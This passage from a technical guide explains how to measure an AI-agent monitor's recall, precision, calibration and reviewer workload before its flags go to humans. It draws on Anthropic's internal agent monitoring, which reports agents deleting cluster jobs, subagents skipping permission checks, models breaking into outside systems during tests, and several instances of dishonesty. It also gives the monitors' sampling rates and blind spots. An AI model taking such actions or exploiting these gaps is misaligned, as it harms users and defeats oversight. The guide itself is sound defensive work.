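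A simpler version sorts items into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band and weights the results by band size. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this for reporting recall and notes that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still assign the labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested banding on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of conversations with firms. Compared with random sampling, taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

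Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined bands with score-based sampling inside each band and tested this on six datasets. The gains varied widely. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels gave an estimate as precise as roughly 900 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset, score-based sampling alone did worse than random sampling, and adding bands fixed this. On another set of digits, score-based sampling alone did better than the combination. These experiments estimated the overall error rate, so they are only indirect evidence about recall.

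### Incident reports and overlapping sources

The team can estimate recall directly from problems found without the monitor's help. Suppose users and staff report 20 confirmed problems in the example week, and the monitor had flagged 16 of them. The estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. The team has to leave out any problem that somebody found because of a flag.

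Like the employee reports at OpenAI, however, this covers only problems that people noticed. Dobi and colleagues point out that users under-report many harms and that some leave violating content unreported because they were looking for it. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two sources to estimate the total number of problems. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch carry a mark. For a monitor the calculation is

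total problems ≈ (found by monitor × found by other source) ÷ found by both

With 40 true flags, 20 reported problems and 16 in both groups, capture-recapture estimates a total of 40 × 20 ÷ 16 = 50 problems. Recall is then 40 ÷ 50 = 80%. This is algebraically the same as dividing 16 by 20, the share of reported problems that were flagged, so capture-recapture adds an estimate of the total but no new evidence about recall.

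The estimate is valid only if the monitor is as likely to catch a reported problem as an unreported one. If the monitor and people both tend to find the same easy cases, the estimate will be too high. Suppose there are 80 problems, 40 conspicuous and 40 well hidden. The monitor catches 36 of the conspicuous ones and 4 of the hidden ones, while people report 18 conspicuous and 2 hidden ones. The overlap would again be about 16, so the team would again calculate a recall of about 80%, when the true recall is 50%.

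More sources help only if they can find different things. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of screening results from people and language models. Of the 316 records that proved eligible, 84 appeared in all nine sets. Another 7 appeared in only one set, and in each case that set came from people. The researchers could verify eligibility only for records that at least one workflow had put forward, so the comparison leaves out any eligible records that every workflow missed.

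Chao's estimator uses the problems that were hardest to find to estimate how many were missed by every source. In its simplest form, it squares the number of problems that exactly one source found and divides by twice the number that exactly two sources found. If 12 problems turned up in one source and 9 in two, about 8 would remain undiscovered (144 ÷ 18). *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tested two versions of the estimator in simulated document reviews, stopping either on the point estimate or, more cautiously, on the 95% interval. One version worked best with the point estimate. For a gate, the interval is safer because counts like 12 and 9 could easily have come out differently. Neither choice accounts for a kind of problem that none of the sources can detect.

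### Planted cases

A team can insert known problems into the monitored activity and count how many the monitor flags, rather than wait for real ones. A planted case might be the record of a session in which an agent copies a fake password to an outside server. Planted cases should enter at the same point and in the same format as real activity. The team keeps a private list of planted cases and excludes them from the figures for precision and base rate.

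If the monitor's true recall on such cases were 90%, the chance of catching 29 in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. Catching all 29 therefore supports a recall above 90% at 95% confidence. With 28 cases the chance would be 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. The table gives the smallest number of cases needed for three recall targets.

| Recall to support at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no miss | Cases needed with one miss |
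|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |

The team has to choose the number of cases and the number of permitted misses before testing begins. If it keeps adding cases after each miss until the total looks good, the confidence level no longer holds. The cases must also be reasonably independent, because testing 29 copies of one scenario is closer to running one test than to running 29.

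Even a perfect result on planted cases applies only to cases like them. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) shows how much the choice of cases can matter. The researchers inserted 27 defects into material for medical papers and asked a language model to review it. The model found 11, a recall of 41%. It caught 5 of 6 wrongly named reporting standards but only 1 of 9 breaches of style conventions and 1 of 5 faults in generated code. It read mainly prose, in which many of the style and code defects were hardly visible. With more naming errors and fewer style errors, the same model would have scored much higher.

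A team should therefore report planted-case results by type. To claim a recall above 90% for each of five types, it needs 29 successes in each, or 145 in all. Past incidents are a good source of types, but the developers may already have tuned the monitor on them, so people who did not build it should write some new cases. Some of these should be slow or disguised, because a planted problem that is obvious to its author is probably easier to catch than a real one. Planting cases before the first stage also tests the second-stage filter. In the example, such a test would measure the combined recall of 72%, which is what matters if people see only the flags that pass the filter.

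### Errors in the labels

All of these methods except planted cases depend on people recognising real problems. At a low base rate, a few wrong labels can matter more than the monitor's own errors. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 unflagged sessions that are all harmless and wrongly label three of them as real problems, an error rate of 0.1%. Scaled up to all unflagged sessions, those three mistakes become 99 apparent misses a week, and the estimated recall falls from 80% to 29%.

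Reviewers' mistakes can also inflate the precision estimate. If reviewers correctly recognise the 40 true flags but wrongly accept 2% of the 1,000 false ones, they count 60 real problems instead of 40, and precision appears to be 5.8% instead of 3.8%. For both reasons, an experienced reviewer should re-examine every item that somebody labels as a real problem, which is practical because there are so few of them.

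The opposite error, labelling a real problem as harmless, also becomes more common when problems are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them. The majority vote of seven students missed even more, because majority voting amplifies errors when the typical voter is wrong more than half the time.

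In a follow-up with 290 users of a medical labelling app, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and gave users immediate feedback on them. When half of these known images were cancerous instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. A monitoring team could similarly raise the share of problems among the known cases it gives its labellers, then use a second review to remove the extra false alarms. The participants were mostly not experts and judged single images, so the effect may differ considerably in size for engineers reading session records.

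Majority votes help when individual reviewers are usually right. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared one professional review with the majority vote of three, using labels from policy experts as the reference. The majority vote raised recall by about three percentage points and lowered the false positive rate by one to two points in both policy areas they tested.

Reviewers often disagree because nobody has defined a real problem precisely enough. For coding agents, the written definition has to specify whether a failed attempt counts, whether deleting a file the agent created counts, and what the user's request authorised. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) gives an example from a classifier of AI security incidents. A deepfake that gets past a content filter could reasonably go into any of three categories, so the definitions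 need a rule for choosing one. The researchers checked the classifier against 1,200 incidents that people had labelled before seeing its answer. Precision ranged from 93% in one category to 13% in another, which a single overall figure would have hidden.

Two people should label at least part of the sample independently, and a third should settle their disagreements and record the reason in the definition. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of police incident logs, used only one human reviewer to correct the model's estimates, which it lists as a limitation. With a single reviewer, nobody can tell how much the result depends on that person's reading of the rules.

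Overall agreement between reviewers is misleading here for the same reason as overall accuracy. Suppose two reviewers each mark 40 of 1,000 flags as real problems, but only 25 flags are marked by both. They agree on 97% of all flags, but on only 25 of the 55 that at least one of them marked as real. The team should report both figures.

### Calibrating scores and severity levels

Many monitors give a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The score is well calibrated if about 80% of the items scored near 0.8 are real problems, and likewise at other levels. To check this, the team groups labelled items into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of real problems. Expected calibration error sums up the gaps:

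expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of items in bin × |average score − share of real problems|)

When problems are rare, this summary can hide a serious fault. Suppose the 1,040 flagged sessions in the example have an average score of 0.90, but only 4% are real problems. Suppose also that the scores of all the other sessions are accurate. The flagged bin is wrong by 86 percentage points but holds 1% of the sessions, so the expected calibration error is only about 0.009. The team should look at the high-scoring bins separately.

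A monitor's scores are likely to overstate the probability of a real problem in live use if developers calibrated it on a test set in which half the items were real problems. In that test set, items scored 0.9 include nine real problems for each harmless item. If live activity has 1,999 harmless sessions for each real problem, sessions with the same evidence include nine real problems for every 1,999 harmless sessions, so each has about a 0.45% probability of being a real problem.

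Recalibration adjusts the scores with labelled data. Epping and colleagues used a formula with two parameters, α and β, which they fitted to items with known answers:

ln(new ÷ (1 − new)) = α × ln(old ÷ (1 − old)) + β

The researchers applied the recalibration formula to the probabilities that the app's users had given for each image. When 20% of the known images were cancerous, recalibrating each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate from 35–40% to around 60%. Recalibrating the group average as well lowered the group's miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. A team should therefore recalibrate the final score that determines whether an item is flagged. If α is positive, the formula doesn't change the ranking of items, so it can correct the meaning of a threshold but can't help a monitor that ranks harmless items above real problems.

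Severity levels need a similar check. Reviewers who have not seen the monitor's ratings rate items from each level on a written scale based on concrete consequences, such as lost data or exposed passwords. The team then reports how many items the monitor rated too high, too low or correctly. Ratings that are too low matter most if only the top level will trigger an urgent response. The top level will usually contain very few items. If it contains five and reviewers confirm four, the 95% interval for its precision runs from 28% to 99%, so the team may need planted cases here too.

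### Correcting the verdicts of a model judge

Human labels are expensive, and many teams use a second language model as a judge to label items in bulk. The judge makes errors of its own, which bias any rate calculated from its verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this bias with a small set of items that both people and the judge have labelled. From this calibration set, the team estimates the judge's recall and false positive rate. It then applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening in 1978:

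true share = (share the judge marks as real − judge's false positive rate) ÷ (judge's recall − judge's false positive rate)

Suppose a team wants to know the precision of the 860 flags that pass the second-stage filter in ten weeks. The judge marks 50% of them as real. On 100 real problems and 100 harmless items labelled by people, the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. The corrected precision is (50 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 43%.

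The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty of the calibration set as well as that of the 860 flags. The variance of the corrected share θ is approximately

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r) ÷ m₁] ÷ (r − f)²

where p is the share that the judge marks as real among n items, r and f are its recall and false positive rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real and harmless items in the calibration set. In the example this gives 43% plus or minus about 9 percentage points.

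Lee and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulated runs per setting, with 1,000 judged items and 200 calibration labels. Their 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals based on the uncorrected verdicts almost never did. They also tested it on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration, the correction reduced the bias for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

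The correction may still be a poor use of human labels. In the precision example, people could label 200 random flags and get an interval of plus or minus 7 points without a judge. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they examined would have given more precise results than using the human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so. According to their formula, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both real and harmless items gives more precise results than the human labels alone only if the true share of real items is between about 17% and 83%. Even a judge that is right 99% of the time gives less precise results than the labels alone when that share falls below about 1%.

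The method is therefore unsuitable for estimating the number of real problems among all 100,000 sessions from the monitor's flags. The monitor flags 1.04% of sessions, almost entirely because of its 1% false positive rate. If the calibration set put that rate at 0.95%, the formula would give 113 real problems a week instead of 50. At 1.05%, the estimate would be negative. Reviewers would have to label about 150,000 harmless sessions to estimate the rate even to within 0.05 percentage points. Dobi and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the false positive rate dominates when violations are rare, and they size their validation samples to include many harmless items.

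A calibration set can also mislead a team that uses it for a different agent. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. For biology questions, the gap between one judge's recall and false positive rate was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing a calibration set between models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring this gap separately for each model before sharing any calibration data. A monitoring team would therefore need to label some sessions from every agent it compares, even if the judge and its instructions stay the same.

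## What to show before flags go to human reviewers

By the end of the shadow phase, a team has estimates of the monitor's precision and recall and a log of how it behaved on live activity. At the first gate, the team uses these results to decide whether to show flags to reviewers. It should write down the criteria before seeing the results, because people who have spent months building a monitor can find reasons to accept almost any figure.

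The standard of evidence for sending flags to human reviewers can be lower than the standard for automatic action, because a wrong flag takes up reviewers' time but does not stop anyone's work.

### The criteria and how to measure them

| Criterion | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at the intended threshold | Share of real problems in a random sample of the flags that reviewers would have received | It determines how much reading each real problem costs |
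| Flags per reviewer per day | Flags in the busiest shadow week, divided by working days and available reviewers | A flag that nobody reads is a missed problem |
| Recall on known and planted cases | Share of cases that reach the reviewers' queue, for each type of problem | Reviewers need to know what they must still find themselves |
| Severity ranking | Position in the queue of the problems that people rate as most serious | Reviewers who run out of time drop the bottom of the queue |
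| Checkable reasons | Share of flags that somebody new to the case can settle from the quoted evidence in the time allowed | Vague reasons lead to long searches or guesses |
| Coverage | Items the monitor read, as a share of the items each source produced | Accuracy figures apply only to activity the monitor reads |
| Delay | Time from the activity to the flag's arrival in the queue, for the slowest 5% of flags | Some harm is reversible only for a short time |
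| Stability | The other seven measures, by week and by type of activity | A good average can hide a team or task on which the monitor fails |

A minimum for precision or recall should apply to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. If reviewers label 200 flags and find 84 real problems, precision is 42%, with an interval from about 35% to 49%. This result meets a minimum of 30% but not 40%.

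Recall can be modest at this gate as long as the existing review continues, because the monitor then adds to what people already find. A monitor that catches half of all data leaks may be worth having, but it becomes dangerous if reviewers believe it catches nearly all of them. The team should therefore tell reviewers the monitor's recall for each type of problem.

The order in which severity ratings place flags in the queue matters more than the ratings themselves. Suppose reviewers have time for the first 40 of the week's 86 flags, and the 86 include five serious problems. The team can use the shadow log to check how many of those five were in the first 40. A monitor that rates everything one level too high would still pass this test, because the order would be the same.

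The quality of the reasons given for flags affects the reviewers' workload. Reviewing 86 flags at ten minutes each takes about 14 hours. That rises to about 24 hours if a third of the flags take half an hour each because the reviewer has to search the whole session for evidence. The team can measure review times before the gate by timing a few people on a sample of logged flags.

Weekly figures vary by chance, so the stability criterion needs some tolerance. With 86 flags a week and a true precision of 42%, the measured precision will usually fall between about 32% and 52%. A steady monitor would therefore fail a requirement that precision exceed 40% every week.

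### Reviewer time and the threshold

The monitor in the previous section's example checks 100,000 sessions a week and raises 1,040 flags, 40 of them correct. At ten minutes a flag, reviewers would need about 173 hours a week to read them all. That is more than four full-time jobs, and over four hours of reading for each real problem. The second-stage filter leaves 86 flags, 36 of them correct. Reviewers could read these in about 14 hours a week, or 24 minutes for each real problem.

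Most reviewers have other work. If each can spare an hour a day, enough to read six flags, the team would need 35 reviewers without the filter and three with it. If each of the 36 real problems also needs an hour of follow-up, that adds 36 hours a week, far more than reading the filtered flags takes.

Raising the threshold also reduces the load but lowers recall. The figures below describe only the first stage. The second row repeats the example, and the other rows are invented.

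| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Flags a week | Precision | Reviewer-hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 3% | about 3,040 | 1.5% | 507 |
| As in the example | 80% | 1% | about 1,040 | 4% | 173 |
| High | 60% | 0.2% | about 230 | 13% | 38 |
| Very high | 40% | 0.05% | about 70 | 29% | 12 |

A team with 15 hours a week and no filter would have to use the very high threshold, and reviewers would see 20 of the 50 real problems. With the filter and the original threshold, they would see 36 for about the same effort. In this example, the filter lets reviewers see 16 more real problems a week, if it performs as well on live flags as the team assumed.

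If a team keeps the threshold low, reviewers can read only 90 of the 1,040 flags in 15 hours. If they picked these at random, they would find only three or four real problems. Reading the highest-scoring flags first avoids this, but it amounts to raising the threshold without recording the new one. The accuracy figures presented at the gate would then apply to the original threshold, not the one in use.

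The limit should also leave some slack. If an ordinary week already fills the available hours, the backlog from a busy week never clears.

### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company monitors the AI agents its staff use and gives figures for a monitor whose flags already go to people. The monitoring happens after the agent has acted, and Anthropic relies on it mainly for harm the company can recover from.

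Two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, read the traffic of most internal users. The first sees only what the agent produces, including its written reasoning. In the most common agent tools, it reads every response that contains extended reasoning. The second also sees the prompt, which normally includes the earlier steps of the session. It reads everything the first monitor flags, plus a 25% sample of exchanges in which agents in those tools take actions.

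A 25% sample covers long sessions much better than short ones. If the selections are independent, the monitor has a 25% chance of reading at least one exchange from a session with a single action, and a 94% chance for a session with ten. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the sampling rate is 0.2%, so even a session with 100 such exchanges has only an 18% chance of entering the sample.

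The first monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it checked, and the second flagged 1%. A later stage drops 95% of the second monitor's flags, leaving about 0.05% of the traffic that monitor checked, and condenses the rest into about 30 summaries a week for a researcher. Across the whole system, researchers read about 50 session records a week, which would take about eight hours at ten minutes each.

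Without the second stage, the proportion of useful flags would probably be very low. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the developer's published account of its tests), reports how often the monitoring found problems. Getting around restrictions and raising the permissions of subordinate agents each occurred in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Clear dishonesty and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in fewer than 0.0002%. If these rates and the 1% flag rate refer to the same traffic, at most about 2% of first-stage flags led to one of these findings.

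To test the second stage, Anthropic took five transcripts from an internal exercise in which staff had acted out attacks and inserted them into a day's traffic. The stage kept four of them. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 28% to 99%, so the pipeline might lose most harmful sessions or hardly any. A team that allows one miss needs 22 planted cases to support a recall above 80%, according to the table in the previous section. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the second stage for the monitor that reads only responses. It also regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall. Once the planted cases exist, repeating the test after each change would take little work.

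The filter lost real problems. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks the likely cause was the second stage's emphasis on the most dangerous behaviour, such as sabotage of safety research. The deletions still clearly violated what the users wanted, and Anthropic would have liked to see them, so the filter's criteria were in effect narrower than the researchers intended. A test set for the first gate should also include destructive accidents, because planted cases of deliberate sabotage would not have exposed this gap.

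The pipeline did find several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's internal use, and several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. This is good evidence that the monitor helped its reviewers, whatever its exact recall.

In the first-stage tests, recall varied widely with the type of case. The monitor that reads only responses flagged 96% of the benchmark conversations Anthropic had selected for stealth, but only 72% of artificial samples of an agent's reasoning. It sometimes missed cases in which the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it. The other monitor flagged all the synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour, but only five of the seven real internal transcripts that staff had identified as reckless or risky (confidence interval 29% to 96%). On MonitorBench, a test set for such monitors, it caught 87% of the hard cases and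 63% when the sessions were very long.

A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later assessed the company's August account for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they relied on the report alone and did no new testing of the monitor.

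### Coverage as a separate criterion

Anthropic updated its description of the system in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, the sampling rates had not changed since April, but the monitor that reads prompts and responses now used the newer Claude Opus 4.8, so the April accuracy figures for that monitor apply to its predecessor. About half of the text from agent tools reached the monitor at some point, and researchers still reviewed about 50 session records a week.

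The blog describes another deletion of cluster jobs, which had a different cause from the two in April. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started subordinate agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People learned of it from the damage itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A better filter could have surfaced the two earlier incidents but not this one, because no monitor read the session.

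In April, Anthropic's offline monitoring also did not cover most evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but misconfigured tests gave it to them. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts with internet access, and in August Anthropic found the fourth case, from January 2026, among them.

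Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. The first search had failed because Anthropic's list of relevant transcripts was incomplete. A team preparing for the gate should therefore base its coverage figure on a full inventory of the places where agents run, rather than the sources it already knows are connected.

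Critics took these incidents as evidence against the monitoring as a whole. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January case, discovered later, extends the delay to about seven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi also doubts Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. The criticism is fair about coverage but has little bearing on how accurately the monitor judges the traffic it does read, so the gate needs separate figures for coverage and accuracy.

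A low number of flags can also indicate missing coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure in a different system, the classifiers that block dangerous requests about biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flags, so anyone counting flags would have seen none. Sending a few planted cases through every source each week would expose this kind of fault quickly.

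Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents running on its most advanced models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). The wider traffic may contain different problems and different harmless activity, so precision and workload need to be measured again.

### Tricorder and the Epic sepsis model

Two older systems show how much reasonable requirements can differ. Google's Tricorder runs automated checks on proposed code changes and shows the findings to developers during code review. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), a check may appear there only if fewer than 10% of its findings are "effective false positives", meaning that the developer takes no positive action after seeing them. Findings must also be easy to understand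 and fix, and the check must have the potential to improve code quality significantly.

This measure differs from precision because a correct warning counts against the check if the developer does not understand it, while a mistaken warning does not if it leads someone to write clearer code. Google tracks the measure through a "not useful" button, and the team disables any check that exceeds the limit until its authors improve it. Across the system, reviewers asked for a fix more than 5,000 times a day, and people clicked "not useful" about 250 times a day. These counts omit developers who silently ignore a finding, so the true share of unhelpful findings may be higher.

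A model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, had a far lower success rate. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

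At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and its precision was 12%. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation. A hospital relying on Epic's figures would have expected a much better model.

The researchers also found that the model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. The hospital would have had about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have improved. Precision alone overstates the model's benefit, because many of its correct alerts concerned patients whom clinicians were already treating. A team introducing a code monitor can similarly use its shadow log to count the monitor's correct flags that ordinary reviewers missed.

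### Whether one bar can serve every monitor

Tricorder's limit would rule out almost any monitor for rare and serious problems. In the 100,000-session example, 58% of flags are wrong even after filtering. Such a monitor needs a looser limit than would suit Tricorder, because the value of a true flag varies far more between uses than the effort of reading a false one.

A rough calculation makes this explicit. Reading a flag is worthwhile if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the harm a true flag prevents, exceeds the cost of reading it. The lowest acceptable precision is therefore

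break-even precision = cost of reading one flag ÷ harm prevented by acting on one true flag

At a precision of 5%, reviewers read 20 flags for each real problem. For a monitor that looks for stolen customer data, that takes 200 minutes at ten minutes a flag. If catching one theft early saves 500 hours of investigation and repair, the break-even precision is only about 0.03%, so 5% is more than enough. A code-review comment might take five minutes to read and, if correct, save half an hour of later work. Its break-even precision is about 17%, so at 5% developers would spend 100 minutes reading comments to save 30.

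Google's limit is much stricter than this calculation would require for such a comment. The calculation assumes that people read carefully whatever the precision, but developers who see mostly useless comments may well start to ignore the useful ones. Code-review findings also reach developers in the middle of other work. Anthropic's flags go to researchers who review such records as part of their job and may be more willing to read through many false flags to find a serious one.

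Even when the potential harm is severe, low precision is acceptable only if there are few flags. Fifty session records a week at 5% precision would contain two or three real problems and take about eight hours to read. At the same precision, 5,000 flags a week would take more than 800 hours, and most teams would leave the bulk of them unread. Low precision also does not make up for low recall. The Epic model's alerts had 12% precision but missed two-thirds of the patients they were supposed to find.

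A numerical standard copied from another organisation is of little use without that organisation's costs and volumes. Teams can use the same list of criteria for every monitor, but each team works out its own numbers from the time its reviewers have and the harm it wants to prevent. A monitor that flags both leaked passwords and untidy code needs two sets of numbers. Otherwise, the frequent minor flags will largely determine the overall precision, and the team may approve or reject the whole monitor based on its least important output.

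## The advisory phase: how reviewers use the flags

Once reviewers see the flags, what happens to a real problem depends on them as well as the monitor, so the accuracy figures from the shadow phase are no longer enough. A reviewer may dismiss a correct flag, act on a wrong one, or stop looking for problems the monitor has not flagged. The team has to measure the reviewer and the monitor together, which requires a record of every decision reviewers make.

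### From the queue to a decision

Suppose a coding agent copies a customer file to an outside server and the monitor flags the session. The flag enters a queue sorted by severity. Each week, the team should also review a few flags drawn at random from the lower part of the queue, because otherwise nobody will know whether the low-severity flags are right.

Simple automatic checks can run before a reviewer sees the flags. *AI in the Pipeline* (Rao, 2025) describes adding a language model to a software company's automated process for building and testing code changes. The model sometimes reported faults that did not exist, in one case calling an imported library unused although the code used it a few lines later. Rao added validators, which try to confirm the model's claim, for example by running a conventional code analyser. A comment that no validator can confirm still appears, but with the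 label "[Advisory]". Validators need testing too. Rao's sample code searches comments for the phrase "unused import", which does not occur in the false comment about the library, so this check would not have caught it.

The reviewer opens the flag, reads the quoted evidence and as much of the session as necessary, and records a verdict: real problem, harmless or undecided. The record should also include the reason and the time spent. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) made a written reason compulsory after a pilot in which some participants finished so fast that they had probably only skimmed the code. In the main experiment, about 10% of the 306 answers still gave no specific reason. Asking reviewers to quote the line that decided the case would give the team something easier to check.

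Reviewers send confirmed problems to the usual incident process and undecided cases to a more experienced reviewer, with a deadline. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes a grading scheme that could help with escalation. Recidiviz, a nonprofit, uses it to check AI tools that write up meetings between parole officers and the people they supervise. Reviewers there grade a text BAD if it could lead to the wrong official response, for example by saying that someone uses drugs when they said they don't. They grade it PARTIAL if its errors cause inconvenience or reduce trust, and GOOD if it contains only minor distortions. Staff investigate the cause of every BAD text. A reviewer of monitoring flags can apply similar grades by asking what would happen if nobody corrected the error.

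Finally, the label goes back to the monitor's developers with the reason for it and the monitor's version. It should also include a note of whether the reviewer had seen the monitor's verdict, because this affects how far the developers can trust the label.

### Measuring the reviewer and the monitor together

The monitor in the running example sends reviewers 86 flags a week, of which 36 are correct. Suppose they decide as follows:

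| | Accepted | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 30 (correct acceptance) | 6 (incorrect dismissal) | 36 |
| Harmless | 5 (incorrect acceptance) | 45 (correct dismissal) | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 51 | 86 |

Precision rises from 42% for the monitor alone to 86% for the accepted flags (30 of 35). Recall falls from 72% to 60%, because the monitor flags and reviewers accept only 30 of the 50 real problems that occur each week. Reviewers may find some of the other 20 during ordinary work, and the team should count those separately.

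The time reviewers spend on each case should be reported with these figures. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, reviewers spend about 29 minutes for each problem they confirm. The spread of times matters as well as the average, because a run of twenty-second dismissals suggests that a reviewer has stopped reading the cases.

The team should also look for problems that neither the monitor nor the reviewer would have found alone. For example, a flag about a deleted folder might lead the reviewer to a leaked password later in the same session. To estimate how often this happens, the team can give the same sessions to other reviewers without the flags, then count the problems that the first reviewers found but both the monitor and the other reviewers missed.

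There may be considerable room for such gains in code review, because people and models find different issues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) classified 447 comments by human reviewers and had ChatGPT review the same changes. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised. It also reported many others, about 40% of which pointed to meaningful faults. A reviewer who relied on ChatGPT to find issues would therefore have missed most of those that people raised.

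Breast cancer screening provides a much larger example of joint measurement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study with more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. The AI marked scans as normal or suspicious only when it was confident, and the radiologists received training before anyone turned on its predictions. According to *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review, 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, 17.6% more than in the control group. The AI-supported group also had a lower recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests. These figures measure what happened to patients, which the AI's accuracy alone does not.

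### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Teams often report the rate at which reviewers agree with the monitor, which for a queue of flags is the share that reviewers accept. In the example, a perfect reviewer would accept 36 of the 86 flags. A reviewer who accepted 36 at random would have the same agreement rate but would catch only about 15 of the 36 real problems. If the team also counts every unflagged session as an agreement, the rate for the decisions in the table is 99.95%, which is as uninformative as overall accuracy.

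Gao and colleagues' experiment shows how easily agreement can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Each of the 34 participants reviewed nine real changes to a Python code collection and decided whether to accept them. An AI recommended accepting or rejecting each change. For three changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw the AI's written reasons, and for the last three, they saw the recommendation, the reasons and detailed explanations attached to highlighted lines of code.

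Participants agreed with the recommendation in 67% of cases when it was given alone, 89% when it came with reasons, and 77% when it came with detailed explanations, although they reported the most trust in the detailed version. Only the difference between 67% and 89% was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a programming error had distributed the changes unevenly among the three conditions, so the 77% figure could be partly accidental.

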